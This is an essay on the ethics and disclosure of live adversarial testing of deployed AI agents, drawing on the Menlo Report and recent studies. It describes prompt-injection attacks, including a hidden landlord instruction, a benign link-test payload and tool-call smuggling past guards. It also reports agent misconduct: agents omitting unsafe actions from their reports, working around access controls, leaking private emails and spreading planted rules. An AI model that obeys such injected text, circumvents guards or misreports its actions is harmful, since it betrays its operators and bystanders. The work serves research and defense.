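# Ethics and disclosure norms for live adversarial testing of deployed AI agents

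## Who is involved when a deployed AI agent is attacked as a test

Live adversarial testing of AI agents means attacking an agent in the service where people use it, to find its faults. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send mail, run code, buy things or post messages as well as answer questions. Security researchers have tested other people's software this way for decades, and they have developed customs about how far a tester may go and how to report what they find. Those customs are harder to apply to agents, because a deployed agent usually works inside somebody's accounts, on data that belongs partly to other people, and a fault may span several companies' products.

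### How an agent works, and how a web page can hijack it

An agent is built around a model that takes in text and produces more text, but cannot open a web page on its own. The surrounding software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output, and adds the results to the next input. It carries out those actions through tools such as a browser, a mail account or a command line. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that the harness can give the model again weeks later. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, treats guardrails as a further layer, made up of hard limits on what the agent can reach and filters that try to detect attacks but sometimes miss them.

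OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a customer who asks an assistant to find an apartment. The harness sends the model this request together with the developer's standing instructions. When the model calls for a listings site, the harness fetches the page and adds its text to what the model has already received. One landlord has hidden a sentence in his listing that tells any AI reading it to recommend his apartment, whatever the customer asked for. The model now has the developer's instructions, the customer's request and the landlord's order in one run of text. If the agent follows the order, the customer gets a worse apartment and probably never finds out why.

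This is prompt injection: instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if the person running it had given them. (Many authors call this the indirect form, and use "direct" for a user who types the attack in personally.)

Programmers tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), thinks the comparison is dangerous. Engineers fixed SQL injection by building queries in which the database engine can never treat the typed text as a command. The same separation can't be built into a language model, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some text as instructions and the rest as data. He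 calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges, and he doubts the problem will ever be completely fixed.

Most attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest against 13 models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models resist better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, though on a broader test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security firm PromptArmor, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. When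 Anthropic's best browser figure was 1.4%, the company wrote that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk, which seems right for any agent that reads the open web all day.

The harm a successful attack can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only recommend apartments can at worst recommend a bad one, but if it also has access to a mailbox, an attacker's email might lead it to look up the owner's bank statements and send them out. The Frontier Model Forum uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A researcher who wants to demonstrate the weakness without stealing data uses a benign payload, a harmless action that shows the attack worked. For example, hidden text might tell the agent to visit a page that the researcher runs, and the server's log would record the visit.

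### The parties and what they control

In a test, the researcher takes the landlord's place. Everyone else in the story also has a role, and each can do different things to prevent or repair the damage.

| Party | What it controls | In the apartment search |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor, which supplies the language model | Training, including how firmly the model favors its developer's instructions over text it reads | The company whose model processes the listing |
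| Agent developer, which builds the software that turns a model into an agent | The harness, the tools on offer, the memory, the pauses for confirmation | The maker of the assistant |
| Platform, the service on which agents act or from which they draw content | What appears on the service, who may post, which automated visitors get in | The listings site |
| Operator, the person or organization that runs a particular agent and bears the consequences | The task, the accounts the agent can reach, the permissions | The apartment hunter |
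| Bystander, who is not the target but may suffer effects | Nothing | A friend whose letters sit in the hunter's mailbox |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the agent in ChatGPT, so it is the obvious recipient for a report about that product. When a small firm builds an agent from one company's model and another's open-source harness, it is less obvious who should receive the report. Operators range from a hobbyist with a laptop to a retailer serving millions of customers. The possible damage depends largely on the operator's choices, because it grows with the permissions the operator has granted.

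Platforms are often the source of injections rather than neutral hosts. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed about 15,400 injections on some 11,700 pages. In the web crawl, which supplied most of the cases, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves, more than half of those in technical headers that human visitors don't see. User comments accounted for 1.8%. Some of the hidden text was meant to promote a product or a person, but much of it was meant to protect content from scraping or to expose automated visitors.

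The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud also sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions, as an anti-abuse measure. In December 2026, the company said it would stop. The platform that a researcher plans to warn about injections may therefore be their source.

### Four settings for a test

Red teaming is the security industry's term for staging an attack to improve the defense. The "red" comes from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and the US National Security Agency applied the method to computer systems in the 1980s. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes the AI version as structured testing, typically done in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. It also criticizes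 AI red teaming for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. This criticism is a large part of the case for live testing, since the real permissions, filters and accounts exist only in the deployed agent. Live testing also creates exposure to harm, which increases steeply from one setting to the next.

Testing on a replica, a private copy of an agent and its surroundings that is cut off from everyone else, exposes people least. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest this way, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios with simulated tools, copied code repositories and mock websites. When an agent marked an urgent email as read, no real person's mailbox was affected. The results can still be dangerous, because an attack that works on a replica can work elsewhere. The organizers published only 95 attacks, all against an open-weight model and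 none of which had transferred to a closed one. Contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so the success rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks and weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed.

A researcher can also be the operator, attacking an agent on a production service from their own account. The mailbox, files and planted web page can all belong to the researcher, while the service's real filters are on. The vendor bears some risk because its machines also serve other customers. Bystanders become involved if the agent writes to a real address or if other people's agents can find the planted page. The researcher may also get into trouble, because OpenAI monitors its platform for people developing injections, and an honest test probably looks much like preparation for a crime.

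Some tests target an agent that belongs to a named organization. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the firm Rein Security described a series of flaws in a major retailer's assistant that could let attackers bypass security controls. The technical steps of such a test are the same with or without the organization's permission. An organization that gives permission has accepted the risk, can set limits, and has someone on hand to stop the test if it goes wrong. When nobody has given permission, staff may spend a night investigating the test as a real intrusion. In either case, customers have not been asked for their consent, though the agent may have access to their orders and addresses.

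The hardest case is testing agents that belong to strangers. The researcher leaves an injection in a public place, such as a code repository or a forum, and waits to see which agents follow it. The researcher can't know beforehand who operates these agents or what they can access. Even at a 1% success rate, a page that 10,000 agents visit would hijack 100 of them. It is also uncertain when the test ends, because an agent can store the injected text and act on it or pass it to other agents after the researcher has taken the page down. If something goes wrong, the researcher often has no way to reach the person affected.

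Some research on deployed agents does not require attacking them. Khodayari and colleagues collected injections that other people had already published and tried them on 13 models in 5,200 controlled trials, with a success rate of at most 8%. This method can measure which injections people have published and how models react to them, but not what a specific stranger's agent would have done with the permissions it had.

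### What happens to a finding

Ordinary software with one vendor has an established process for disclosing flaws, usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder first tells the party that can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The international standard is ISO/IEC 29147, which the United States adopted as ANSI's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2019). It defines a vulnerability as a behavior or set of conditions that violates a security policy, even an unwritten one, which is broad enough to include an agent that obeys a landlord.

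A researcher who finds a flaw sends the vendor a report that describes it, estimates its impact and includes the smallest demonstration needed to convince the vendor. The vendor then confirms the flaw. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a July 2026 guide from American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies, suggests a first response within two or three business days. The vendor develops a fix, ideally lets the researcher check it, and agrees with the researcher on a publication date. Both keep the flaw private until that date, a period called the embargo. If the vendor is hard to reach, a coordinator such as a national response team can step in. The last step in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is deployment, when the people who run the software install the fix. This can happen overnight if the agent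 runs on a company's own servers, but if operators run it on their own machines, each of them has to install the fix.

A published vulnerability normally gets a CVE, a public identifier with a record of the affected products and the cause. Defenders use it to check whether their systems are affected. Some vendors also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI pays for prompt injections when the researcher shows how they could realistically expose user data.

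Vendors usually attach testing rules to these programs. CISA and its partners advise vendors to allow a wide range of methods but only the exploitation needed to confirm a flaw, and to prohibit harm to systems, data or users. Their list of things a vendor may forbid includes social engineering, presumably meaning tricking the staff. But OpenAI defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, so if a vendor copies the list unchanged, testers won't know whether they may use prompt injection on its agent.

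The larger difficulty is that the route assumes a vendor that can fix the flaw. In the apartment search, the model vendor could train the model to better resist such orders, the developer could add a confirmation step, and the site could strip hidden text from its listings. Each could also say that the other two should fix it. Multi-party disclosure, the form of CVD in which several organizations must act on or hear about the same flaw, exists for cases like this, but somebody still has to decide whom to include and whether to include the operators.

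Before testing a promising attack, a researcher has to decide whether it is acceptable to run it at all when the agents, accounts or data belong to other people. The Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, is the usual starting point for that decision. If the attack works, the researcher then has to work out whom they must tell, and when.

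## What the Menlo Report requires, applied to AI agents

Computer scientists, lawyers and US officials drafted *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) over sixteen months, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. They had in mind research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and traffic measurement, where a researcher handles a machine while a person behind it bears the risk. The report doesn't mention AI agents, but anyone who attacks a stranger's agent is in the same situation.

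### From "human subjects" to harm to humans

The group built on the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American document on research with human subjects. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), the companion volume to the Menlo Report, traces Belmont back to medical abuses. The best known took place in Tuskegee, Alabama, where doctors withheld penicillin from poor Black men with syphilis to watch the disease run its course. After that study became public in 1972, Congress created the commission that wrote Belmont, and federal departments turned the report's principles into a regulation, the Common Rule. The rule requires federally funded researchers who work with human subjects to get approval from an ethics board, which reviews research for risk to people.

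The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who plants text on a forum and counts which agents obey it can claim in good faith that the study has no human subjects. Some review boards reasoned the same way about security research. Finn and Shilton (2023), in *Ethics governance development*, interviewed eleven people who had worked on the Menlo Report and heard that boards often gave security researchers unhelpful advice or dismissed their projects as outside the board's purview.

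The Menlo group wanted researchers to ask instead whether their work has "human-harming potential", whoever or whatever the formal subject is. Finn and Shilton quote one participant who told colleagues claiming to work with bytes and not humans that a doctor could just as well claim to work only with blood samples. The group's examples include malware on somebody's computer, implanted medical devices and the controllers that run power plants and other infrastructure. The group also read the old definition more broadly than many boards did. "Intervention" covers manipulating a person's environment, and the group thought this could include the person's computing devices and automated household appliances. An agent with access to someone's mail and bank card could reasonably be added to that list.

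The group named scale, speed, tight coupling, decentralization and opacity as features that make harm in computing research hard to foresee, and agents have all of them. Bailey and colleagues contrast computing research with a drug trial, in which each needle takes time to prepare and the drug takes time to work, so doctors can halt the study when the first patients react badly. A hidden instruction on a web page reaches every agent that loads the page, and each may act on it within seconds, before any human has read it.

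Tight coupling means that one device or system gives access to many others. The companion's example was the smartphone, which holds a person's contacts and bank passwords and can control home appliances and cars remotely. An agent can use all of these in a single task. Decentralization matters most when something has gone wrong, because the researcher who caused the problem must rely on the platform to delete the text, the agent developer to ship a patch and the operator to revoke a password.

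The researcher can't see the people behind the agents, and those people can't see much of what their agents do. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) simulated ordinary errors and recorded how agents responded. The agents left about half of their seriously unsafe actions out of their final reports to the user, so an operator harmed by a test might never find out.

### The four principles

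The Menlo Report takes three of its principles from the Belmont Report. *Respect for Persons* means that people take part voluntarily and know what they have agreed to. The Menlo Report extends this principle to people who are not being studied but whose computers or data the research affects. *Beneficence* means avoiding harm and weighing probable harms against probable benefits. Only benefits to society count, so the researcher's publication does not. The Menlo Report does not demand zero risk, and warns that averting every risk would discourage useful research.

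*Justice* concerns who carries the burden of research. The Menlo Report says that researchers should not target a population because it is convenient. Tests that leave an injection in a public place may conflict with this principle, because the agents that obey will tend to be the ones with weaker models and looser permissions. Hobbyists and small firms would then bear most of the risk, while companies with security teams would also benefit from the published findings.

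The group added the fourth principle, *Respect for Law and Public Interest*. Under it, researchers should check the relevant laws and contracts beforehand and be open about their methods and results. Finn and Shilton describe it as a compromise between members who wanted ethics boards to oversee network research and members who thought existing law was enough. If law and public interest conflict, the Menlo Report's only advice is to have a defensible justification and accept the consequences.

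### A link test, and who has a stake in it

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many deployed agents obey strangers. She posts a message on a public forum that agents read, with a benign payload: a hidden sentence tells any agent to open a page on her server, which logs each visit. (The security firm Zenity's campaign on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was a live test of this general kind.)

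The Menlo Report requires a researcher to list everyone with a stake in the work before applying its principles. Bailey and colleagues sort these stakeholders into three groups. Primary stakeholders are the people who ultimately benefit or are harmed, which in the link test means the operators and any bystanders. Secondary stakeholders are intermediaries, here the forum, the agent developers and the model vendors. Key stakeholders can determine whether the project succeeds. They include the researcher, any vendor able to fix the flaw, and criminals who might copy her text.

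A researcher could easily overlook some people, such as the security staff of an employer whose network an agent runs on. They would see an unexplained connection to an unknown server.

Conferences now ask for this kind of analysis. *MUZZLE* (2026), which presents an automated tool for attacking web agents, includes an ethics statement that follows a conference's guidelines. Every attack ran in a closed sandbox, and the statement lists as stakeholders two agent developers and Mozilla, which makes the sandbox. It omits the operators of those developers' agents. The sandbox protected these operators from the test, but they still have an interest in what attackers can learn from the paper.

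### Four conditions for going ahead without consent

Informed consent requires notice, comprehension and voluntariness, and the researcher can't give notice to operators she can't identify. The Menlo group knew this problem from botnets, where a study may involve hundreds of thousands of infected home computers. An ethics board can waive consent, under the Common Rule as it stood in 2012, if four conditions all hold:

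1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
3. Nobody could practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
4. Whenever appropriate, the subjects receive further information afterward.

The group was stricter about new experiments than about existing data. The link test is a new experiment, and for those the group wrote that a board may insist on consent unless the researcher can show that there is no risk at all.

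#### Minimal risk

The Menlo group told boards to judge risk against what people encounter in normal computer use, including crashes, malware and exposed messages. By that measure, loading one page poses a trivial risk. Some agents also routinely encounter hostile text. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.6 million posts from Moltbook and used a rough pattern search to flag 9,247 of them, or 0.35%, as likely prompt injections. A researcher could argue that one more harmless injection hardly changes the risk.

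If the danger people already face determines how much risk researchers may impose on them, researchers may impose the most risk on the people criminals attack most. That is hard to reconcile with the Menlo Report's principle of Justice.

An agent might also do more than load the page. Jha and colleagues ran agents 2,000 times on simple tasks and introduced an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a dead link or a request limit. In 64.9% of the runs, the agent took an unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as probing websites, emailing strangers or working around access controls. In 406 successful runs without such an error, they found one medium-severity case, which they count as measurement error.

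In one trial run, an agent looking for a file on a researcher's website got a "not found" reply. It then searched the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them, including a safety benchmark that contained requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

For the link test this has a practical consequence. If the researcher shuts down her server while her text is still on the forum, every agent that obeys will run into a dead link. She should keep the page up until the text is gone, and probably for some time after that, because agents may have stored the link. (The agents in the experiment were trying to finish their own users' tasks, and might give up sooner on a stranger's link.)

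#### Why 1,000 agents differ from one

Suppose a visit has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful side effect, such as the agent sending an embarrassing email about the link or using up the operator's paid allowance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that 1,000 agents all cause no harm is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one harmful side effect is therefore about 63%.

| Agents that follow the instruction | Chance of at least one harmful side effect |
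|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The researcher could truthfully tell each operator that the risk is one in a thousand and still expect to hurt somebody among them. The waiver condition refers to risk to "the subjects", which a board could read as the risk to each person. But Bailey and colleagues also ask researchers to consider how many people a project may harm, and the link test looks much worse by that measure.

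Treating failures as independent is a simplification, because many agents share a model or a harness and the same flaw can make them fail together. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 agents fail or none do, the chance of any harm falls to 0.1%, but the harm would reach every operator. On average, one operator is harmed whether the agents fail independently or all together.

The figure of 0.1% is also an assumption, and a researcher would have to confirm it on replicas. Even if none of the 406 error-free runs had caused an incident, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.7%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an incident, which would cost about $1,350 at the roughly 45 cents a run that Jha and colleagues paid for tests with GPT-5. Keeping the chance of any harm among 1,000 agents below 5% would require a rate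 under 1 in 19,500, and confirming that would take nearly 60,000 runs without an incident, at a cost of about $26,000. Many research groups can afford these sums, so a researcher can't easily cite cost as a reason to skip the replica stage. However, replicas represent only the configurations the researcher thought to build.

#### Rights and welfare

An operator is entitled to decide what their own agent does, and a prompt injection overrides that decision. Opening links is part of an agent's job, so an operator who sends one to a public forum arguably accepts that it will read whatever is there and open ordinary links. But opening an ordinary link doesn't show whether strangers can hijack the agent. A test measures that flaw better when its hidden instruction goes more plainly against the operator's wishes, which also makes it harder to claim that the operator's rights are unaffected.

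#### Practicability

Bailey and colleagues say that researchers may proceed without consent only if obtaining it is "impracticable, not just difficult or inconvenient". They also ask whether simulated or isolated environments could give the same results, either for the early stages of the work or for all of it. A researcher who only wants to know whether an attack works can usually find out by testing a replica.

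She could also recruit operators who agree to be attacked at an unannounced time in the next three months. That keeps the surprise and uses real agents with their real permissions. The volunteers would probably be more careful than average, so the results would understate the problem. The third condition therefore holds, if at all, only for the narrow question of how common the weakness is among the agents that ordinary people run.

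#### Information afterward

Boards that waive consent often require researchers to tell people afterward that they were studied, and to destroy their data on request. This is difficult in the link test because the server log may contain little more than network addresses. The page could carry a notice to the operator, but the agent might not pass it on, and adding an instruction to do so would be a second injection.

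A researcher could reach some operators on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,335 agents there and found that 35.3% had an owner's X account listed. Contacting those owners would fulfill the duty for about a third of the agents. It would also turn an anonymous count of vulnerable agents into a record of which named people run them.

As designed, the link test doesn't qualify for a waiver if its purpose is to show that the attack works. If its purpose is to measure how common the weakness is, the test arguably meets the third condition, but it's doubtful that it meets the other three. A small first batch, a stage run on a replica, and the forum's cooperation would each reduce the risk.

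### Platforms as proxies

The Menlo group allowed for consent by proxy where individual consent is impracticable. A network or platform owner has a contract with its users and may be able to consent on their behalf, provided the risk is minimal. The group saw drawbacks. Providers differ in how well they understand a request and how willing they are to help, and the ones that agree may not have typical users. If every provider had a veto, useful research might become impossible. But the group thought it undesirable to do risky research without at least telling the providers.

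A proxy's authority to consent may not cover everything an AI agent can access. A forum can reasonably agree to host a test message, and its terms of service might tell users to expect such tests. But the agent that reads the message may also have access to its operator's mailbox and company files, and the forum has no agreement with anyone about those. The agent developer or the model vendor has a closer relationship with the operator, but neither has a contract with the people who wrote the emails in the mailbox. The Menlo Report states explicitly that consent from one member of a group is not consent from the others.

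The platform's agreement is still worth having because the platform can delete the message quickly, pass a notice to account holders and tell the researcher about complaints. The agreement also matters because a board's waiver gives no protection under laws that require the owner's authorization, which the section on law and contract covers.

### Are operators research subjects?

The two Moltbook datasets show that researchers have not settled whether human-subject protections apply to data from AI agents. Feng and colleagues reasoned that these protections "do not directly apply" because humans only watch the platform, so the data contain no personally identifiable information about them. But they acknowledged that many of the agents are linked to human X accounts, and said that they do not analyze or report information that identifies owners.

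Gautam and colleagues reached the same formal conclusion, that their archive involves no human subjects and needs no board approval. But they acknowledged that operators may not have expected or consented to their agents' output being archived. They argued that collecting the posts was acceptable because they were already public. They also withheld data on which agents follow each other, because clusters in it might reveal that certain agents share an owner. This only partly protects owners' identities, since the published table of agents has a column for owners' X handles.

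Both teams only read what was already public, and their conclusion is defensible for their studies, but extending it to live attacks on the same agents would be a mistake. Unlike reading an agent's post, an injection makes the operator's software act through the operator's accounts and at the operator's expense. Under the group's broad reading of "intervention", that is arguably manipulation of a person's environment. A board that reads the definition narrowly could still say that the researcher learned about software, not about a living individual. The Menlo test of potential harm avoids this dispute, because an operator who can lose money or data needs protection under either reading.

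### Preparing for harm, and for publication

Bailey and colleagues ask for two plans before the research starts: a response plan for reasonably foreseeable harms and a contingency plan for unlikely but severe ones. The Menlo Report adds a list of contacts to notify. Researchers who can't reach everyone affected should notify service providers or others with the authority and ability to limit the damage. They may have to report serious incidents to the ethics board immediately, and the board can stop the study.

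For the link test, this would mean finding out beforehand who at the forum can delete the message at night, setting a stopping rule, such as ending the test after 50 visits or the first complaint, and logging only what the count requires about each visitor. A stopping rule is less effective here than in a drug trial because agents act quickly and other agents may have copied the text elsewhere. The researcher could limit this problem by showing the message for a few minutes, then waiting several days before showing it again.

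The group discusses publication under Justice. Announcing a vulnerability burdens the developers who must fix it, and in the short term it may help attackers more than users, since attackers can often act faster. One researcher interviewed by Finn and Shilton drew a contrast with cancer research, pointing out that criminals can read published findings and adapt. Bailey and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly attackers exploit vulnerable systems over time with how quickly defenders repair them.

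Attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw in an agent especially quickly, because an injection is ordinary text that anyone can copy, while the repair may require retraining a model. But delaying disclosure is useful only if somebody is working on a repair. *MUZZLE* reported its attacks to the two agent developers, and as of June 16, 2026, neither had responded. The companion volume sets no deadline for such cases, but it lists considerations, including the organization's record with researchers and the likelihood that criminals will exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it.

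### Two criticisms

One complaint is that the Menlo Report is not binding. The Department of Homeland Security published it for comment in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and received sixteen comments. According to Finn and Shilton, the department never finished turning it into a federal rule, and the agencies that fund computer science never formally adopted it. Some of the report's authors regretted this, while others had never wanted regulation. Few professional ethicists and no representatives of the public attended the meetings.

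Conferences have supplied some of the missing enforcement. By 2017 six major venues for security and network research had added ethics requirements to their calls for papers, and a committee can reject a paper that ignores them. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) note in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* that two leading conferences cited the Menlo Report by name in 2022 and 2023. It isn't clear how much of this the report caused. The first of the six venues introduced its requirement in 2009, three years before the report came out, although two of the report's authors sat on that venue's committee.

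A more basic weakness of enforcement by conferences is that the committee sees the paper on a live agent test only after the attack has taken place. The committee also has no authority over a security company that publishes its findings on its own blog, even though the Menlo group meant the guidelines for corporate and independent researchers too.

Kohno and colleagues point out that principles can also conflict, and a researcher then needs a rule for which comes first. They imagine a flaw in an implanted medical device whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody can repair the flaw, and by assumption nobody will ever exploit it. Respect for Persons favors telling the patients, who have a right to know what is in their bodies. Beneficence favors silence, because some frightened patients would have the device removed and lose ten years of life. The link test presents a similar conflict, because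 a thousand operators would face a small risk that none of them accepted, while the findings might protect a million others.

Kohno and colleagues don't offer a ranking of their own, and they credit Menlo with making ethical practice possible for people who aren't ethicists. They also warn researchers against choosing whichever framework justifies a project they have already decided on.

On consent, the Menlo rules partly rank competing considerations. None of the four conditions for waiving consent concerns the value of the findings, so a researcher can't justify more than minimal risk by promising an important result. Deciding whether to tell people afterward does require weighing those considerations. In the Menlo group's example, researchers send fake phishing emails, and the people deceived might suffer more from learning about the deception than from a real attack. The group left that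 judgment to the ethics board.

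## The case for testing only with permission

The most cautious position on live testing is that a researcher may attack an agent only if its operator has agreed. Under this rule she can test her own agents, build replicas, recruit volunteers or work under contract. She can't leave an injection where strangers' agents will find it, even if the payload is harmless.

The argument for requiring permission is that an agent has access to its operator's passwords, mailbox and money, and a test could put them at risk. Even if the researcher asks the agent to do only something harmless, it may do something else. Rehearsing the test on a replica helps less than it would with ordinary software, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) add in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI models routinely fail in ways people don't predict,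 sometimes only in rare situations, and that the cause is often unclear even afterward.

A researcher who attacks a stranger's agent imposes a risk she can't measure on someone who never agreed to it. On this view, even a large benefit to society isn't enough to justify the test, because the person who bears the risk has the best claim to decide whether to take it. Permission also makes the test safer, because an operator who knows about it can remove real data beforehand and restore a backup afterward.

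The rule would be very costly if permitted tests taught researchers little, but they have turned up a great deal.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to break six agents (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account, memory files and access to a private Discord chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, and the other participants interacted with it without any authority over it.

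The paper describes eleven failures. In the first, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher twice approved what Ash called the "nuclear" option, Ash wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

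Outsiders also got hold of private data. One claimed to be in a hurry, and Ash sent him a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, then disclosed it along with bank details when asked for the whole email. The mailbox belonged to a fictional graphic designer. A researcher posing as Ash's owner got Ash to delete its memory files and give him administrative access.

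Some of the damage was to the machines. When a researcher sent ten emails with large attachments, the mail server stopped working. Two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept replying for about an hour, and one of them set up a background job with no end date.

Agents could also spread a problem to other agents. One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to store a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit later. Ash followed some of the rules he planted, removed people from the Discord server, and sent the link to another agent without being asked.

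Several attacks failed. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored mail, and one refused to pass hidden instructions to other agents.

Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. They describe the system as early-stage. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which says that an agent should serve one user and that untrusted people should have no direct access to its chat channels. The study is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but weak evidence about an assistant whose owner follows that advice.

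It also gives mixed support to the claim that testers can't foresee what an agent will do. The wiped mail setup is a weak example, because Ash had described the option and the researcher had approved it. A better example began when two agents were asked to compare notes on their recent projects. One of them, Flux, processed its own earlier messages as if a second copy of itself had written them. It then began posting its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy, though nobody had asked for any code.

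In another example, Ash refused to follow the planted rules about half the time, and the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Compliance depended on the wording as well as the action requested, so a rehearsal with one wording doesn't reliably predict how the agent will respond to another.

### What got out of the laboratory

The virtual machines kept the agents away from their owners' personal files, but the agents could still send messages. Ash published an account of its first week on Moltbook and named six researchers in the laboratory without their consent. After another post, about the deleted secret, acquaintances outside the laboratory told the team that someone else's agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for credential theft.

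In a test after the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as the owner falsely told Ash there was an emergency because a named man was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list and other people. Within minutes, participants wrote to ask about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, and failed only because the site had temporarily suspended its account for unrelated reasons.

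The owners had agreed to all this, but their agreement couldn't cover everyone who received a message or was named in a post. The paper's ethics statement is about the concentration of power over AI and doesn't discuss consent or review by an ethics board.

Supporters of testing only with permission can cite these incidents. If a team that controlled the agents, the machines and the chat server couldn't contain the effects, a researcher who plants text on a public forum has little hope of doing so. But the incidents also show that the operator's permission is not enough by itself. A permitted test still needs closed outgoing channels, or at least someone who reviews messages before they are sent.

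### Finding a fault on one's own machines

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) is a stricter example. It studies agents in which a guard, a program that approves or blocks each action, stands between the model and the tools. The model writes its request as structured text. The guard checks that text, then a second program, the executor, reads the same text and carries out the approved action. If the two programs interpret ambiguous text differently, the guard can approve one action while the executor performs another. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call this tool-call smuggling.

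In their airline example, a customer asks an agent to cancel a reservation. An attacker who controls a relay between the model and the tools alters the request. The guard reads the customer's own reservation number and approves, but the executor cancels a different customer's flight. The log shows only the approved cancellation, so an audit would find nothing wrong.

The airline and the "other customer" were both part of a benchmark. The researchers ran every experiment on accounts, servers and machines that they owned, and paid for their own access to the models. They assessed the work against the Menlo principles for each group with a stake in it: users of agents, maintainers of the affected software, model providers and operators of tool servers. They sent nine private reports to eight projects and, while those reports were open, identified the affected components in the paper only by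 letter.

The study was thorough despite these precautions. It compared twelve programs that read such requests and five that check them, and found that most pairs disagreed on some inputs. It also tested ten models. In one attack, a malicious tool server imitated a legitimate one and added a field to its request form, which leaked the user's workstation name in 29 of 30 trials. Another attack worked when the altered request was written by hand but never when a real model had to write it. Only running the whole chain could show this difference. The study also introduced a defense in which the guard and the executor share a single reading of the request. It stopped all 7,412 inputs that the study crafted to defeat it.

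Testing from one's own account also reveals parts of the live service. In several experiments, Anthropic's production filter stopped requests to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model answered. Testing a copy of the surrounding software with no connection to the real service would not have revealed this.

In one comparison, Llama-4-Scout received a document with the same planted instruction 25 times and followed it seven times (28%). At that rate, a researcher who rehearsed three times would have about a 37% chance (0.72³) of never seeing the model comply. Ten rehearsals would reduce that chance to about 4%. More rehearsals can therefore account for much of the variation in a known model, but they don't help with a stranger's agent that runs a model the researcher never rehearsed with.

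Other teams have contained their attacks on agents in similar ways. *MUZZLE* used a closed sandbox, and *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which automates the search for weaknesses in production agents, attacked them only in sandboxes. Researchers can target a commercial agent this way without involving any customer's copy of it.

### Watching real attackers

Researchers can also learn about live attacks without carrying any out. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for such attacks on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many GitHub projects use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write text that those agents will read. Users can also include comments that don't appear on the page but remain in the raw text an agent receives.

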